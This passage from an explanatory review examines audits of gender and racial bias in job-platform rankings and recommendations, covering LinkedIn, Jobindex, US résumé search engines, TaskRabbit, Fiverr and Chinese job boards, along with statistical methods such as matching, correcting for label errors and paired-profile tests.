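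The same averages suggest that the gap may not disappear by place 75. In the specific searches, women's shortfall was 4.6 points at 25 places and 5.3 points at 100. In the job-title searches, it shrank from 4.3 points to 2.6. None of these figures adjusts for qualifications.

### Who stays on the first page

Candidates benefit from staying visible, though a recruiter who repeats a search may want to see new people. Behzad and colleagues measured turnover, the share of a group's candidates in the first *k* places who were no longer there on a later day. In the job-title searches, 39 percent of the women on the first page were gone the next day, compared with 34 percent of the men. After four days, 81 percent of the women and 73 percent of the men were gone.

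Across both kinds of search, women's turnover was about 7 points higher than men's in the first 25 places and 4 points higher in the first 50. The difference was not significant in the first 75 or 100. The auditors couldn't tell whether people disappeared because someone had hired them or because LinkedIn had reordered the list.

The difference in turnover between men and women may partly result from the difference in their ranks. A candidate in place 24 leaves the first page as soon as two people overtake them, while the candidate in first place stays until 25 people do. If women tend to rank lower on the page, more of them will drop off even if LinkedIn's scores fluctuate equally for everyone. An auditor could check this by comparing turnover among men and women who started at the same rank.

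Behzad and colleagues also wanted to submit synthetic profiles, which would have let them change one feature at a time. LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks made this difficult, and they had ethical concerns about continuing. They propose that LinkedIn give researchers test accounts that real recruiters never see.

### Jobindex and the choice of candidate pool

Kaya and Bogers could analyse internal records of the 58,765 jobs because Kaya works at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. For each job, software recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them before searching the database or go straight to the search.

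The study compares the rate at which women were chosen with the rate for men. To measure the software alone, Kaya and Bogers counted the candidates at the top of the recommended list as chosen, taking as many as the recruiter contacted for that job.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software alone (top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
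| Recruiters who looked at them first, then searched | 0.854 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produce the fairest lists. Within the combined group, the ratio was 0.791 for candidates recruiters contacted from the recommended list and 0.876 for those they found by searching afterwards. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations influenced the later searches.

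The comparison can't establish this, because recruiters decided job by job whether to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The study's figures suggest the two sets of jobs differed from the start. Among all 100 recommended candidates, the ratio was 0.659 for jobs where recruiters looked at the list and 0.642 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.61 where they skipped it. The software worked the same way in both cases, so that difference of about 0.05 must come from the jobs or the available candidates. It is as large as the difference between the recruiters' results (0.854 − 0.813 = 0.041, although the paper prints 0.063). Randomly assigning jobs to the two procedures would avoid this problem.

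The study calls its measure "conditional demographic parity", which normally means comparing selection rates among qualified candidates. But the pool in the main results is every CV online, so the condition excludes nobody and the ratios don't adjust for differences in qualifications.

Within job categories, where the mix of occupations matters much less, the ratios for contacted candidates varied widely. Women's rate was 0.59 times men's among electricians and 0.37 times in telecommunications, but 1.39 times in executive management.

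Comparing the first page with a retrieved pool, as in the LinkedIn audit, has a different weakness because it misses disparities that arise during retrieval. Suppose a database contains 500 female and 500 male accountants, and a recruiter searches for "financial reporting". The search retrieves 200 women and 300 men, because fewer women used that phrase in their profiles. The first page shows 10 women and 15 men, which matches the 40% share of women in the retrieved pool, although women make up half the database.

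| Candidate pool | Women's share of pool | Women's share of first page | Women's skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved profiles | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| All accountants in the database | 50% | 40% | −0.22 |

The ranking looks perfectly balanced when compared with the retrieved pool. The search had already dropped 300 women and 200 men before the ranking began, but this is visible only in a comparison with the larger pool. LinkedIn's re-ranking would leave this page unchanged because its target is based on the people who matched the search.

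An auditor with access to the database can compare the top results with both the retrieved candidates and a larger pool, which shows whether a gap arises in retrieval or ranking. The larger pool should contain only people in the same occupation and area, or the mix of jobs will dominate the result. Outside auditors often have to use labour statistics instead. Behzad and colleagues found much larger gaps when they used national figures for each occupation than when they used the first 200 results as the pool. The national figures may not describe New York, and the ranking itself determines who appears in the first 200 results.

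### Inferring gender and race from names

Neither study had a recorded gender for every candidate. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account. Kaya and Bogers inferred the missing genders from first names, using the gender most often recorded with each name in about 600,000 CVs on which people had stated their gender. In tests on people whose gender they knew, this method assigned a gender to 94.5 percent and was almost always right. They found the same main patterns when they used only CVs with a self-reported gender.

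Behzad and colleagues labelled candidates using US records of baby names, then used commercial services for names missing from them. This left 2.3 percent of candidates unlabelled. Two of the auditors checked 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and photos, and agreed with the automatic label in 95 percent of cases.

Race was much harder to identify. Software that guesses race from first and last names agreed with the human checkers on only 65.5 percent of 400 profiles when choosing among four categories. With two categories, non-Hispanic white and everyone else, agreement rose to 72 percent. The checkers agreed with each other on 88 percent. The auditors found no consistent racial pattern in the rankings, but labels this inaccurate could have hidden one.

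The effect of random errors is simple to calculate. Let *t* be women's true share of the first page, *p* their true share of the pool and *e* the chance that a person of either gender gets the wrong label. The auditor counts the correctly labelled women plus the mislabelled men:

measured share of the first page = *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*t*

The pool follows the same formula with *p* in place of *t*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

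measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

Suppose the pool is half men and half women, but women hold only 40 percent of the first page, a gap of 10 points. With gender labels that are 95 percent accurate, the auditor measures 90 percent of that gap, or 9 points. With labels that are 72 percent accurate, the auditor measures only 44 percent of it, or 4.4 points, which could easily be mistaken for chance in a small sample.

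Labelling errors distort ratios even more when one group is small. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of the pool and 5 percent of the first page, which is half its expected share. If 5 percent of people in each group get the wrong label, the auditor will measure the minority as 14 percent of the pool and 9.5 percent of the first page, or 68 percent of its expected share. Most of the distortion comes from mislabelled members of the majority, because even a few percent of a large majority can make up a third of the people labelled as the minority.

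These formulas assume that a wrong label is unrelated to a person's rank. This assumption can fail when the auditor's software labels people by name, because a ranker or recruiter may react to the same names. Suppose 30 percent of white candidates reach the first page. Half of the Black candidates have distinctive names, and 10 percent of them reach the first page. The software labels the other half as white, and 30 percent of them reach it. Overall, 20 percent of Black candidates reach the first page, so the true gap is 10 points. But because the software counts half of the Black candidates as white, the auditor compares 30 percent with 10 percent and reports a gap of 20 points.

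*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) cites a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes understated disparities and sometimes overstated them, though it could still be useful for finding their direction. The paper's own proof concerns online ad delivery. If a platform favours a group according to people's true race, and label errors don't otherwise affect delivery, inferred labels always understate the difference between groups. If the platform treats the groups equally, the measured difference is zero.

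Imana and colleagues correct for errors in inferred race by first measuring them in a sample of people whose race is known. One common method infers race from surname and location. In voter records from North Carolina, 47 percent of the people it labelled Black were white, and 14 percent of those it labelled white were Black. Errors of that size would shrink the measured difference in ad delivery between the two groups to a little over a third of the true difference. Imana and colleagues use the error rates to estimate how many members of each group saw an ad, then repeat the statistical test with the corrected counts. In simulations, this detected differences that the uncorrected test missed because the samples or the differences were small.

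An auditor of rankings can make a simpler correction by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2*e*. Dividing 4.4 points by 0.44 recovers the true gap of 10 points. But the margin of error grows by the same factor, so 4.4 ± 3 points becomes 10 ± 7 points. The error rate *e* is also an estimate, and an auditor has to measure it on people similar to those in the audit. Imana and colleagues treat the error rates as known and leave the uncertainty in those rates to later work.

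### Whether equal exposure leads to equal shortlisting

In their TaskRabbit experiment, Sühr and colleagues also tested how much re-ranking changes whom people choose. Each list contained seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, and others saw the same workers after LinkedIn's algorithm had moved women up.

| Job | Women among first picks, TaskRabbit order | Women among first picks, re-ranked |
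|---|---|---|
| Moving help | 10.3% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% |

Re-ranking brought women's share close to 30 percent, which is what they would get if choices were unrelated to gender, record or rank. The effect was smaller over all four picks. For event staffing, women's share rose only from 29.9 to 32.4 percent. The effect also depended on the candidates. In one set of workers, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and even after re-ranking they received only 12 to 17 percent of first picks. Since experience is a plausible reason to prefer someone, that result doesn't by itself show discrimination by the participants.

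Fabris, Rus and colleagues, in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (2026), controlled for this by writing 200 candidate profiles for ten jobs in western Europe, giving candidates with European and non-European names the same range of education, experience and skills. Other people rated the profiles with the names and organisations removed. The researchers then asked 142 online workers to shortlist one or three people from lists of 10 or 20.

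When the lists followed the ratings, the two groups had nearly equal exposure, but non-European candidates were still 12 percent less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist. When the researchers ordered the lists to favour Europeans, the difference grew to 22 percent. Favouring non-Europeans reduced it to 1 percent but gave them no advantage.

The asymmetry was greatest in tasks where participants chose mostly from the top of the list. In those tasks, non-European candidates were 41 percent less likely to be shortlisted when the order favoured Europeans, 19 percent less likely when it followed the ratings and 2 percent less likely when it favoured non-Europeans. An audit that measured only exposure would have treated the orders favouring each group as equally biased in opposite directions.

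Non-European candidates with European jobs and degrees had an 18 percent chance of being shortlisted, about the same as Europeans at 17 percent, so foreign names don't seem to explain the difference. The chance was only 12 percent for those presented as recent migrants, who had foreign employers and degrees and described their work in less common terms. Raters who couldn't see the organisations also scored the migrants slightly lower, perhaps because of the wording. So participants may have been reacting to unfamiliar qualifications as well as to foreignness. Most of them weren't recruiters, and the re-ordering was probably more extreme than a real platform would use.

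The experiment also shows why a single exposure curve can mislead. Participants chose someone from the bottom half of the list 31 percent of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, but only 18 percent of the time when their qualifications varied widely. The same position, such as place 15, can therefore give a candidate a better chance of being chosen in one search than in another.

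Recruiters' choices can also narrow a gap. Jobindex recruiters who skipped the recommendations viewed women's CVs at 0.69 times the rate of men's, but contacted women at 0.81 times the rate of men. Unlike the participants in the two experiments, these recruiters didn't see candidates' names.

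## Comparing real candidates with similar recorded qualifications

The raw gaps at LinkedIn and Jobindex might shrink if an auditor compared only men and women with similar profiles. The main example of such a comparison is an audit of the résumé search engines of the US job boards Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder.

For *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018) searched for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. Their three largest regressions have a combined 854,535 observations, so the figure probably counts appearances in search results, and a person who appeared in two searches would count twice. The rankings date from May 2017 or earlier, because Chen's dissertation, *Measuring algorithms in online marketplaces* (2017), was accepted that month and used the same data. The sites have probably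 changed their software since.

The auditors turned each profile into a set of numbers between 0 and 1. The job title score is the share of the title's keywords that match the search, so a "software designer" scores 0.5 in a search for "software engineer". The education score rises in equal steps from no schooling to a professional degree. The scores for experience and the date of the last profile edit show the candidate's position relative to everyone else in the same list, so the most experienced candidate scores 1 for experience. The gender score is the probability, inferred from the first name, that the candidate is a man.

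### Regressing rank on the recorded features

A regression estimates how much each feature contributes to rank when the others stay the same. The audit's model has this form:

log₂(rank) = baseline for the search + (coefficient × feature, added up over all features) + *g* × probability of being a man

A negative coefficient means a smaller rank number, and so a better place. Because of the logarithm, a man's expected rank number is 2^*g* times that of a woman with the same recorded features. Among CareerBuilder's top 100 candidates, *g* was −0.071, so a man's expected rank number was about 5 percent smaller (2^−0.071 ≈ 0.95). If the woman was in place 40, the man would be in place 38. On Indeed, *g* was −0.042, so his expected rank number was about 3 percent smaller, which would put him in place 39.

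Chen and colleagues fitted 12 such models, each using either the top 1,000 or the top 100 results from a site, and either all candidates or a matched subset. The table shows each gender coefficient as the percentage by which a man's rank number was smaller.

| | Top 1,000, all | Top 1,000, matched | Top 100, all | Top 100, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Monster | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
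| CareerBuilder | 2.7% | 1.4% (not significant) | 4.8% | 3.7% |

All 12 estimates favour men, and 11 are statistically significant. These 11 are weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be, because the samples overlap. The top 100 is part of the top 1,000, and the matched candidates are part of the full set. Chen and colleagues describe the coefficient as essentially the same size in every model, but the largest is about six times the smallest.

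The gender gap is much smaller than the effects of some other features. For Indeed's top 100, the coefficient for recency of the last edit was −2.05, which means that going from the least to the most recently edited résumé would reduce the rank number by about three quarters, for example from 80 to 19. A woman could offset the whole gender gap on Indeed by having a résumé edited more recently than another 2 percent of the list (0.042 ÷ 2.053 ≈ 0.02).

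The sites also differed on experience, which went with a better rank on Monster and a slightly worse one on Indeed. In Monster's top 100, the most experienced candidate had a rank number about 60 percent smaller, or closer to the top, than an otherwise similar candidate with the least experience. On Indeed, the more experienced candidate's number was 8 percent larger. An auditor who assumed that every ranker rewards experience would have misinterpreted Indeed's results.

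To check the fit, Chen and colleagues used the regressions to predict the order of each list. They scored the predictions with nDCG, a measure from search-engine research that gives the top places more weight and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. Most lists of matched candidates scored above 0.9, a level they call extremely strong. However, high nDCG scores are easy to get on long lists. If relevance falls in equal steps from the first place to the last, a random order scores about 0.90 on a list of 1,000 and 0.85 on a list of 100. The ranking may therefore have depended quite heavily on things the auditors didn't record.

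### Coarsened exact matching

The regression assumes that each feature has a constant effect that doesn't depend on the other features. If a tenth year of experience matters less than a second, or if experience matters more in some occupations, the estimated effect of gender may include part of that pattern. Matching relies less on this assumption because it compares similar people.

The strictest version pairs men and women with identical values on every feature. When Chen and colleagues tried this, they could keep less than 1 percent of the candidates. They then used coarsened exact matching, which has four steps:

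1. The auditor divides each feature into bins. Chen and colleagues used seven bins for experience (0–1, 1–5, 5–8, 8–10, 10–15, 15–20 and over 20 years) and five for the last edit, from the past week to more than a year ago. Job title searched, city and education had to match exactly.
2. The auditor sorts candidates into cells, each containing people who share a bin on every feature, and discards any cell that doesn't include both men and women.
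3. The auditor checks balance, meaning that the remaining men and women have similar averages on every feature.
4. The auditor compares the ranks of the men and women who remain.

Here is an invented search for accountants in Chicago in which all ten candidates have bachelor's degrees:

| Experience and last edit | Men's places | Women's places |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 years, this week | 3, 5 | none |
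| 5–8 years, this month | 14, 22 | 18, 24 |
| 1–5 years, two months ago | none | 40 |
| 5–8 years, over a year ago | 61 | 63, 69 |

On average, the men rank 21st and the women 43rd, a raw gap of about 22 places. Matching discards the first and third rows. The gap is three places in the second row and five in the fourth. Each of these rows has two women, so they get equal weight and the average gap is four places. The auditor has to compare people within rows before combining the results. Averaging the men and women separately across both remaining rows would give a gap of 11 places, because two thirds of those men, but only half of those women, have recently edited résumés.

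Matching also removed the two men at the top of the list. No woman had a comparable record, so the data can't show how the ranker would have treated a woman who did. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. A regression would still produce an estimate for such cases, but only by extrapolating from other candidates.

### Who remained after matching

Coarsened matching kept 39 percent of the candidates in Indeed's top 1,000 whom the auditors had labelled as men or women, 35 percent on Monster and 52 percent on CareerBuilder. The remaining men and women were much more alike. On Indeed, for example, the difference in their average experience fell by 97 percent.

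But the remaining candidates were unlike those in the original lists. In Indeed's top 1,000, the average score for how well candidates' listed skills fit the search was originally 0.050 for men and 0.042 for women. After matching, it was 0.004 for both. The average score for job title fell from about 0.29 to 0.21. People whose skills don't fit the search at all are easy to pair, while someone with an unusual combination of relevant skills is often the only person in their cell, so matching removes them. The matched estimate therefore mostly describes candidates with generic profiles, and recruiters are probably more interested in the people who were removed.

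The audit's balance tables also include average ranks. In this table, a positive number means that women were lower in the list than men.

| Women's average place minus men's | All | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Indeed, top 1,000 | −3.3 | −3.0 |
| Monster, top 1,000 | 25.4 | 5.4 |
| CareerBuilder, top 1,000 | 38.0 | 0.7 |
| Indeed, top 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Monster, top 100 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| CareerBuilder, top 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

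CareerBuilder's 38-place gap combines results from lists of very different lengths. The site returned an average of about 97 candidates per search, yet the average rank was above 200, so some lists must have been very long. Candidates in long lists tend to have larger rank numbers. If women appeared in long lists more often, their average rank would be worse even if each list treated them equally. Matching compares people from the same search, which probably explains much of the drop to 0.7.

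On Indeed, women in the top 1,000 ranked about three places higher than men on average, both before and after matching, but the regressions showed a small advantage for men. This is probably because the regressions use the logarithm of rank, which gives a move from place 2 to place 1 the same weight as a move from 1,000 to 500. Men can therefore come out ahead in the regressions if they do better near the top and worse further down, which is consistent with the top-100 figures.

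*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) shows that this problem is general. In data from a résumé search engine, a dating service and a web search engine, the same ranking can appear biased for or against a group, depending on how users' attention falls with rank. On a hiring site, the top of the list usually matters most, so the logarithm seems a better choice here than the plain average. An auditor should still report both when they give opposite results.

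The top-100 results leave out everyone below place 100. If a ranker moves a woman from place 95 to place 105, she drops out of the data instead of adding to the gap, so the estimated gap may be too small.

### An adjusted gap without gender as an input

Chen and colleagues also ran controlled experiments to test whether the three sites used inferred gender as an input to their rankings. According to the paper's abstract, none did so explicitly. *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines* (Balajiee, 2020) is a doctoral student's notes on a talk by Wilson, one of the auditors. According to these notes, the team also checked whether the engines extracted details from résumés that candidates hadn't entered in the profile form, such as their university, and found no significant evidence that they did.

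The results of the experiments and the regressions are compatible, because the experiments test only for a direct effect of gender. A gap of 1 to 5 percent still has several possible explanations.

The education score leaves out the subject of a degree, and the experience score leaves out the kind of work someone did. If a search for "electrical engineer" favours people whose earlier jobs involved power systems, and more of the men have held such jobs, the regression will show a gap in men's favour that comes from this unrecorded difference in experience.

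These comparisons measure qualifications crudely. A "programmer" scores zero for job title in a search for "software engineer", although a search engine might treat the two as synonyms. The experience bins are also wide, so a man with 7.9 years and a woman with 5.1 count as a match.

**Proxies.** The rankers may reward wording that men use more often than women with the same background.

If recruiters' past clicks affect a site's ranking, an experiment with newly created profiles would miss that effect, because those profiles have no click history.

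An incorrect model could also produce a gap, but matching makes this less likely, since men remained ahead in all six matched regressions and the difference was statistically significant in five. The site may have nothing to fix if the gap comes from relevant experience that the auditors couldn't see, but it does have something to fix if the cause is wording or clicks.

### How strong an unrecorded feature would have to be

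Although auditors can't adjust for a feature they didn't record, they can calculate how large its influence would have to be to account for the gap. In a linear regression, leaving out a feature shifts the gender coefficient by:

effect of the feature on log₂(rank) × average difference in the feature between men and women with the same recorded profile

An unrecorded feature can explain the whole gap only if its effect on rank, multiplied by the gender difference in that feature, equals the gender coefficient. The stronger the feature's effect on rank, the smaller the gender difference needed.

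The table applies this to the top-100 regressions with all candidates, assuming the unrecorded feature is as powerful as the strongest one the auditors recorded on each site. The last column gives the largest average difference between men and women in any recorded feature, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| | Gender coefficient | Strongest recorded feature | Difference needed | Largest recorded difference |
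|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 0.042 | recency of edit, 2.05 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Monster | 0.028 | experience, 1.30 | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| CareerBuilder | 0.071 | job title match, 1.26 | 0.056 | 0.034 |

On Indeed, a difference of 0.02 would be enough. For example, if a certificate moved its holders from place 80 to place 19, and 32 percent of the men and 30 percent of otherwise similar women had it, the gap would disappear. Recorded features already differ by that much between men and women, so a difference of this size is plausible. It is less plausible that the auditors overlooked a feature as powerful as recency. A feature as powerful as job title match on Indeed (0.52) would need a difference of 0.08, more than three times the largest they recorded.

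CareerBuilder's gap is the largest and is harder to attribute to a single feature, because even one with a very strong effect would need a larger gender difference than any the auditors found. But four weaker features, each with an effect of 0.5 and a gender difference of 0.035, would together account for nearly all of it. The auditors also recorded only five features on CareerBuilder besides gender, compared with 11 on Indeed and 12 on Monster, and none of the five covered skills.

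The Indeed and Monster estimates are fragile by this test, and CareerBuilder's is somewhat more robust. An unrecorded feature could also hide a larger gap. Even a feature that explains the gap could be a proxy unrelated to the job.

### TaskRabbit and Fiverr

In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák, Wagner and colleagues used regression to study two sites where customers hire freelancers. In late 2015 they collected the profiles of all 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit and of 9,788 workers on Fiverr, which sells online services such as translation and logo design. They paid people to label each worker's gender and race from the profile photo, because customers also see the photo.

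On TaskRabbit, the auditors compared workers with similar ratings, reviews, completed tasks, length of membership and recent activity. Gender had no significant relationship with rank overall. When the auditors let the effect of gender vary by race, white women and Black men ranked significantly lower than white men, while Black women ranked higher. These opposite gender effects had largely cancelled out in the overall result. The differences in rank were modest. Mic reported in *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* that white men averaged place 6.5 out of 15 and Black men 7.4.

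The disadvantaged groups also changed from city to city, so a single rule that penalises a particular group probably doesn't explain the gaps. Hannák and colleagues think TaskRabbit's algorithm probably learned from customers' behaviour. They found that white women received 10 percent fewer reviews than white men with similar experience, and that Black workers received lower ratings. However, the ranking regression already adjusts for average ratings and the number of reviews. Biased feedback could explain the remaining gap only if the algorithm uses feedback that those two numbers don't capture, such as clicks, or gives extra weight to negative reviews. Adjusting for biased ratings may also hide part of the disadvantage in the ranking.

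On Fiverr, the auditors found no relationship between rank and gender or race. They tried to predict each worker's average rank, then whether the worker appeared in the top 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of results. None of their variables predicted either outcome, including customer ratings, which Fiverr said it used to rank workers by default. The auditors also couldn't label the gender and race of 56 percent of the workers, often because the profile had no photo of a person. The result is some evidence against a large gap among workers with recognisable photos. It is little help in judging how Fiverr treated equally qualified people, because the auditors never found out which qualifications affected its ranking.

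### When the auditor sees everything the decision-maker saw

Unrecorded qualifications are less of a problem in studies of recruiters, because a recruiter browsing a site can act only on what it displays. In *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms*, Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021) tracked which profiles recruiters saw and which candidates they contacted on a Swiss government-affiliated job site, and used machine learning to adjust for every characteristic visible on the site. The Swiss National Science Foundation, in *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*, reports that the data covered more than 450,000 searches between March and December 2017, in which recruiters saw 16.9 million profiles and opened 3.4 million.

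Recruiters contacted members of ethnic minorities up to 19 percent less often than otherwise similar Swiss candidates, according to LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021). Skills that the researchers couldn't see can't easily explain that difference, because the recruiters couldn't see them either. Statistical discrimination remains possible, for example if recruiters took a foreign name as a sign of poor German.

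The study measures recruiters' choices, and an outside auditor can't apply the same reasoning to a ranking algorithm because the algorithm may use past clicks, replies and other data that never appear on a profile. Only the platform, or an auditor with access to its records, can adjust for everything the algorithm used.

Jobindex has records that would suit such a comparison. Kaya and Bogers describe its database, which recruiters can filter by education, work and management experience, language skills, salary expectations and type of contract. An auditor could match men and women on these fields within each occupation and then compare how often the software recommended them. The auditor would also have to compare the text of the CVs, because the software uses it.

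## Testing live platforms with paired profiles and paired job ads

A paired-profile test avoids the problem of unrecorded qualifications because the auditor invents the candidates. The two profiles in a pair differ only in a signal such as a first name or an entry in the gender field, so the test measures the direct effect.

### From employers to algorithms

Social scientists first used the method on employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan mailed and faxed about 5,000 invented résumés in response to newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively white or Black name. Employers called back about 9.7 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.5 percent of those with Black names.

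Online applications made much larger experiments possible. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average. Because each company received hundreds of applications, the researchers could also compare companies, and they found that a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

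Computer scientists then applied the idea to software. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes an early study which found that Google accounts set to female received fewer ads for high-paying jobs than accounts set to male. The study couldn't establish whether Google's algorithm or competition between advertisers was responsible.

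Software is in some ways easier to test than employers. An employer who receives two identical résumés will get suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random so that other differences would average out. An auditor can give a ranking algorithm exact copies. Zhang and Kuhn add that a job board profile needs only a few form fields, with no cover letter or layout, and that auditors can have a fictitious job seeker take a series of actions and track their effects. The main obstacle is getting fictitious profiles onto platforms such as LinkedIn, which use spam detection and identity checks to block them.

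### Building the pairs

The auditor builds a test profile from real profiles and job ads in the occupation, because a profile that never appears in a search has no rank to compare. Zhang and Kuhn, for example, used 50 job ads and 50 résumés for each type of job on each board. The auditor then copies the profile and gives one copy a man's name and the other a woman's.

Some other differences are unavoidable, because platforms usually require a separate email address or phone number for each account, and one account has to be created before the other. Auditors should therefore toss a coin, once everything else is in place, to decide which copy becomes the man's. The older account keeps its advantage, but it is as likely to be the woman's as the man's, so the advantage tends to cancel out over many pairs.

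The auditor also has to keep the two accounts' histories the same. Either both accounts click on nothing, or both follow the same script at the same times. Even correcting a typo in one profile could spoil the comparison. On Indeed, how recently someone had edited their résumé was more strongly related to rank than anything else Chen and colleagues recorded.

Next, the auditor repeats each search. In the job-title searches of the LinkedIn audit, more than a third of the people on the first page were gone the next day, so a single search doesn't reliably show where a profile usually ranks. Repeating the search ten times gives a better estimate for that pair, but the auditor should average the results and count the pair once.

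Finally, the audit includes control pairs, in which the two profiles have the same gender and differ only in unavoidable details, so any difference in their ranks is noise.

### When two profiles compete in one list

If both copies appear in the same search results, each can affect the other's rank. Statisticians call this interference.

Suppose a ranker ignores gender and gives both profiles in a pair a score of 7.3. One still has to come first, and the software may break ties by account age. If older accounts win and the auditor always created the man's account first, the man will rank higher in every pair. Randomising the order of creation prevents this. But if the ranker takes 0.001 points off women's scores, the man will still rank higher in every pair, usually by a single place, because few real candidates score between 7.299 and 7.3. The result would look overwhelming even though the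 penalty hardly ever moves a woman below a real competitor. Auditors should therefore report how far apart the two profiles rank as well as how often the man ranks higher.

Platforms may also deliberately separate similar profiles. Software that removes duplicates could drop one copy, and software that balances the list by gender, as LinkedIn's did in 2019, could move the woman's profile up or down depending on who else is in the results. A recruiter who has just opened the first copy also has little reason to open the second. If the ranker learns from clicks, this could widen a gap that began as a tie-break.

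The safest way to keep paired profiles from affecting each other's ranking is to publish only one at a time. The auditor can post the man's profile one week and the woman's the next, and reverse the order for half of the pairs. The other candidates and the ranker may change between the two weeks, which adds noise, so this design needs more pairs. Spreading the pairs across many cities and occupations also helps, because a hundred invented accountants in one small town would change the list for everybody.

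### A sign test, and what control pairs add

Suppose the man and woman have different ranks in 100 male–female pairs, and the man ranks higher in 60. The sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if a fair coin toss decided who ranked higher in each pair. The test ignores tied pairs.

*p* = 2 × (probability of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses) ≈ 0.057

The factor of two is there because 60 wins for women would have been just as surprising. The result narrowly misses significance at the usual threshold of 0.05, and 61 wins would have reached it, with a *p* of 0.035. The data are compatible with men winning anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent of such pairs, so they don't show that the platform treats men and women equally. If the true figure were 60 percent, an auditor would need about 200 pairs with different ranks to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

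The test assumes that the pairs are independent. A single change in the ranking software may affect all ten pairs in the same search, so 100 pairs from ten searches provide less evidence than 100 pairs from 100 searches.

If a coin toss decided which copy became the man's, the sign test doesn't need control pairs, because the expected result without discrimination is 50 wins in 100 pairs. Control pairs are still useful, partly because they can catch mistakes. Suppose the auditor forgot the coin toss and always created the man's account first. If the older account also ranks higher in 59 of 100 control pairs, the age of the accounts probably explains the 60 wins for men. If it ranks higher in only 50, account age is a less likely explanation but can't be ruled out, because both counts are subject to chance and the difference between 60 and 50 has a *p* of about 0.16. Randomising is easy and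 gives the test much more statistical power.

Control pairs also show how far apart identical profiles ordinarily rank. If male and female copies end up nine places apart on average, but two identical men end up eight places apart, most of the nine-place gap is noise. The relevant measure is the average signed difference, in which places gained by women cancel places gained by men, and it might be only one place.

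Some outcomes measure how much two profiles' results differ but not which profile does better. For example, an auditor might find that 10 percent of the jobs offered to a male and a female profile differ. Only control pairs can then show whether 10 percent is more than the platform's usual variation.

### Zhang and Kuhn's audit of four Chinese job boards

The largest test of this kind on job boards is Zhang and Kuhn's audit of China's four biggest boards, which together have over 100 million active job seekers a month. It compares the jobs the boards recommend to men and women. Each profile gets its own list of recommendations, so paired profiles don't compete for places as they would in a recruiter's search.

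Zhang and Kuhn chose 35 combinations of industry and occupation on each board, including mostly male, mostly female and mixed ones. For each combination, they created a younger pair of profiles with three years of experience and an older pair with 13 in each of four cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen). This made 2,240 profiles, or 1,120 pairs, across the four boards. The profiles in each pair had the same education, employer, salary and job goals. They differed in first name and in the gender field, which all four boards require.

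The experiment had several rounds:

- **Round 0.** Both profiles in a pair went public at the same time, and the researchers immediately recorded up to 100 recommended jobs for each.
- **Rounds 1 to 3.** Every two weeks, both profiles logged in. The researchers recorded how many recruiters had viewed each one and which ten jobs were at the top of its list. Both profiles applied to their top ten jobs, then refreshed the page, and the researchers recorded the new top ten.
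- **Round 4.** After another two weeks, the researchers counted the views one last time.

The male and female profiles followed the same rule, always applying to the jobs the board listed at the top. By April 2021, they had received 177,320 recommendations for 81,231 different job ads.

According to the November 2025 version of the paper, 87.6 percent of the recommended ads were the same for both members of a pair. The table shows how women's recommendations differed from men's, both overall and among the 12.4 percent that only one member of a pair saw.

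| Women's recommendations compared with men's | Ads that only one of the pair saw | All recommended ads |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

The overall figures are roughly 0.124 times the figures for unshared ads. The pay gap is about 390 yuan a year, compared with an average advertised salary of about 206,000 yuan.

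To measure stereotypical content, Zhang and Kuhn identified 172 common words and phrases in the ads and checked each one against published word lists, a survey of Chinese respondents, a survey on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and ChatGPT's classification. A word scored one point for each source that classified it as typical of jobs for women, and an ad's score was the sum of its words' scores. The researchers also tested which words appeared more often in one gender's ads, with a correction for running 172 tests. The largest difference was for words for a person's figure, which were 18 percentage points more common in ads that only the woman saw than in ads that only the man saw. "Careful" and "patient" were also more common in the women's ads, while "leadership", "night work" and "pressure" were more common in the men's.

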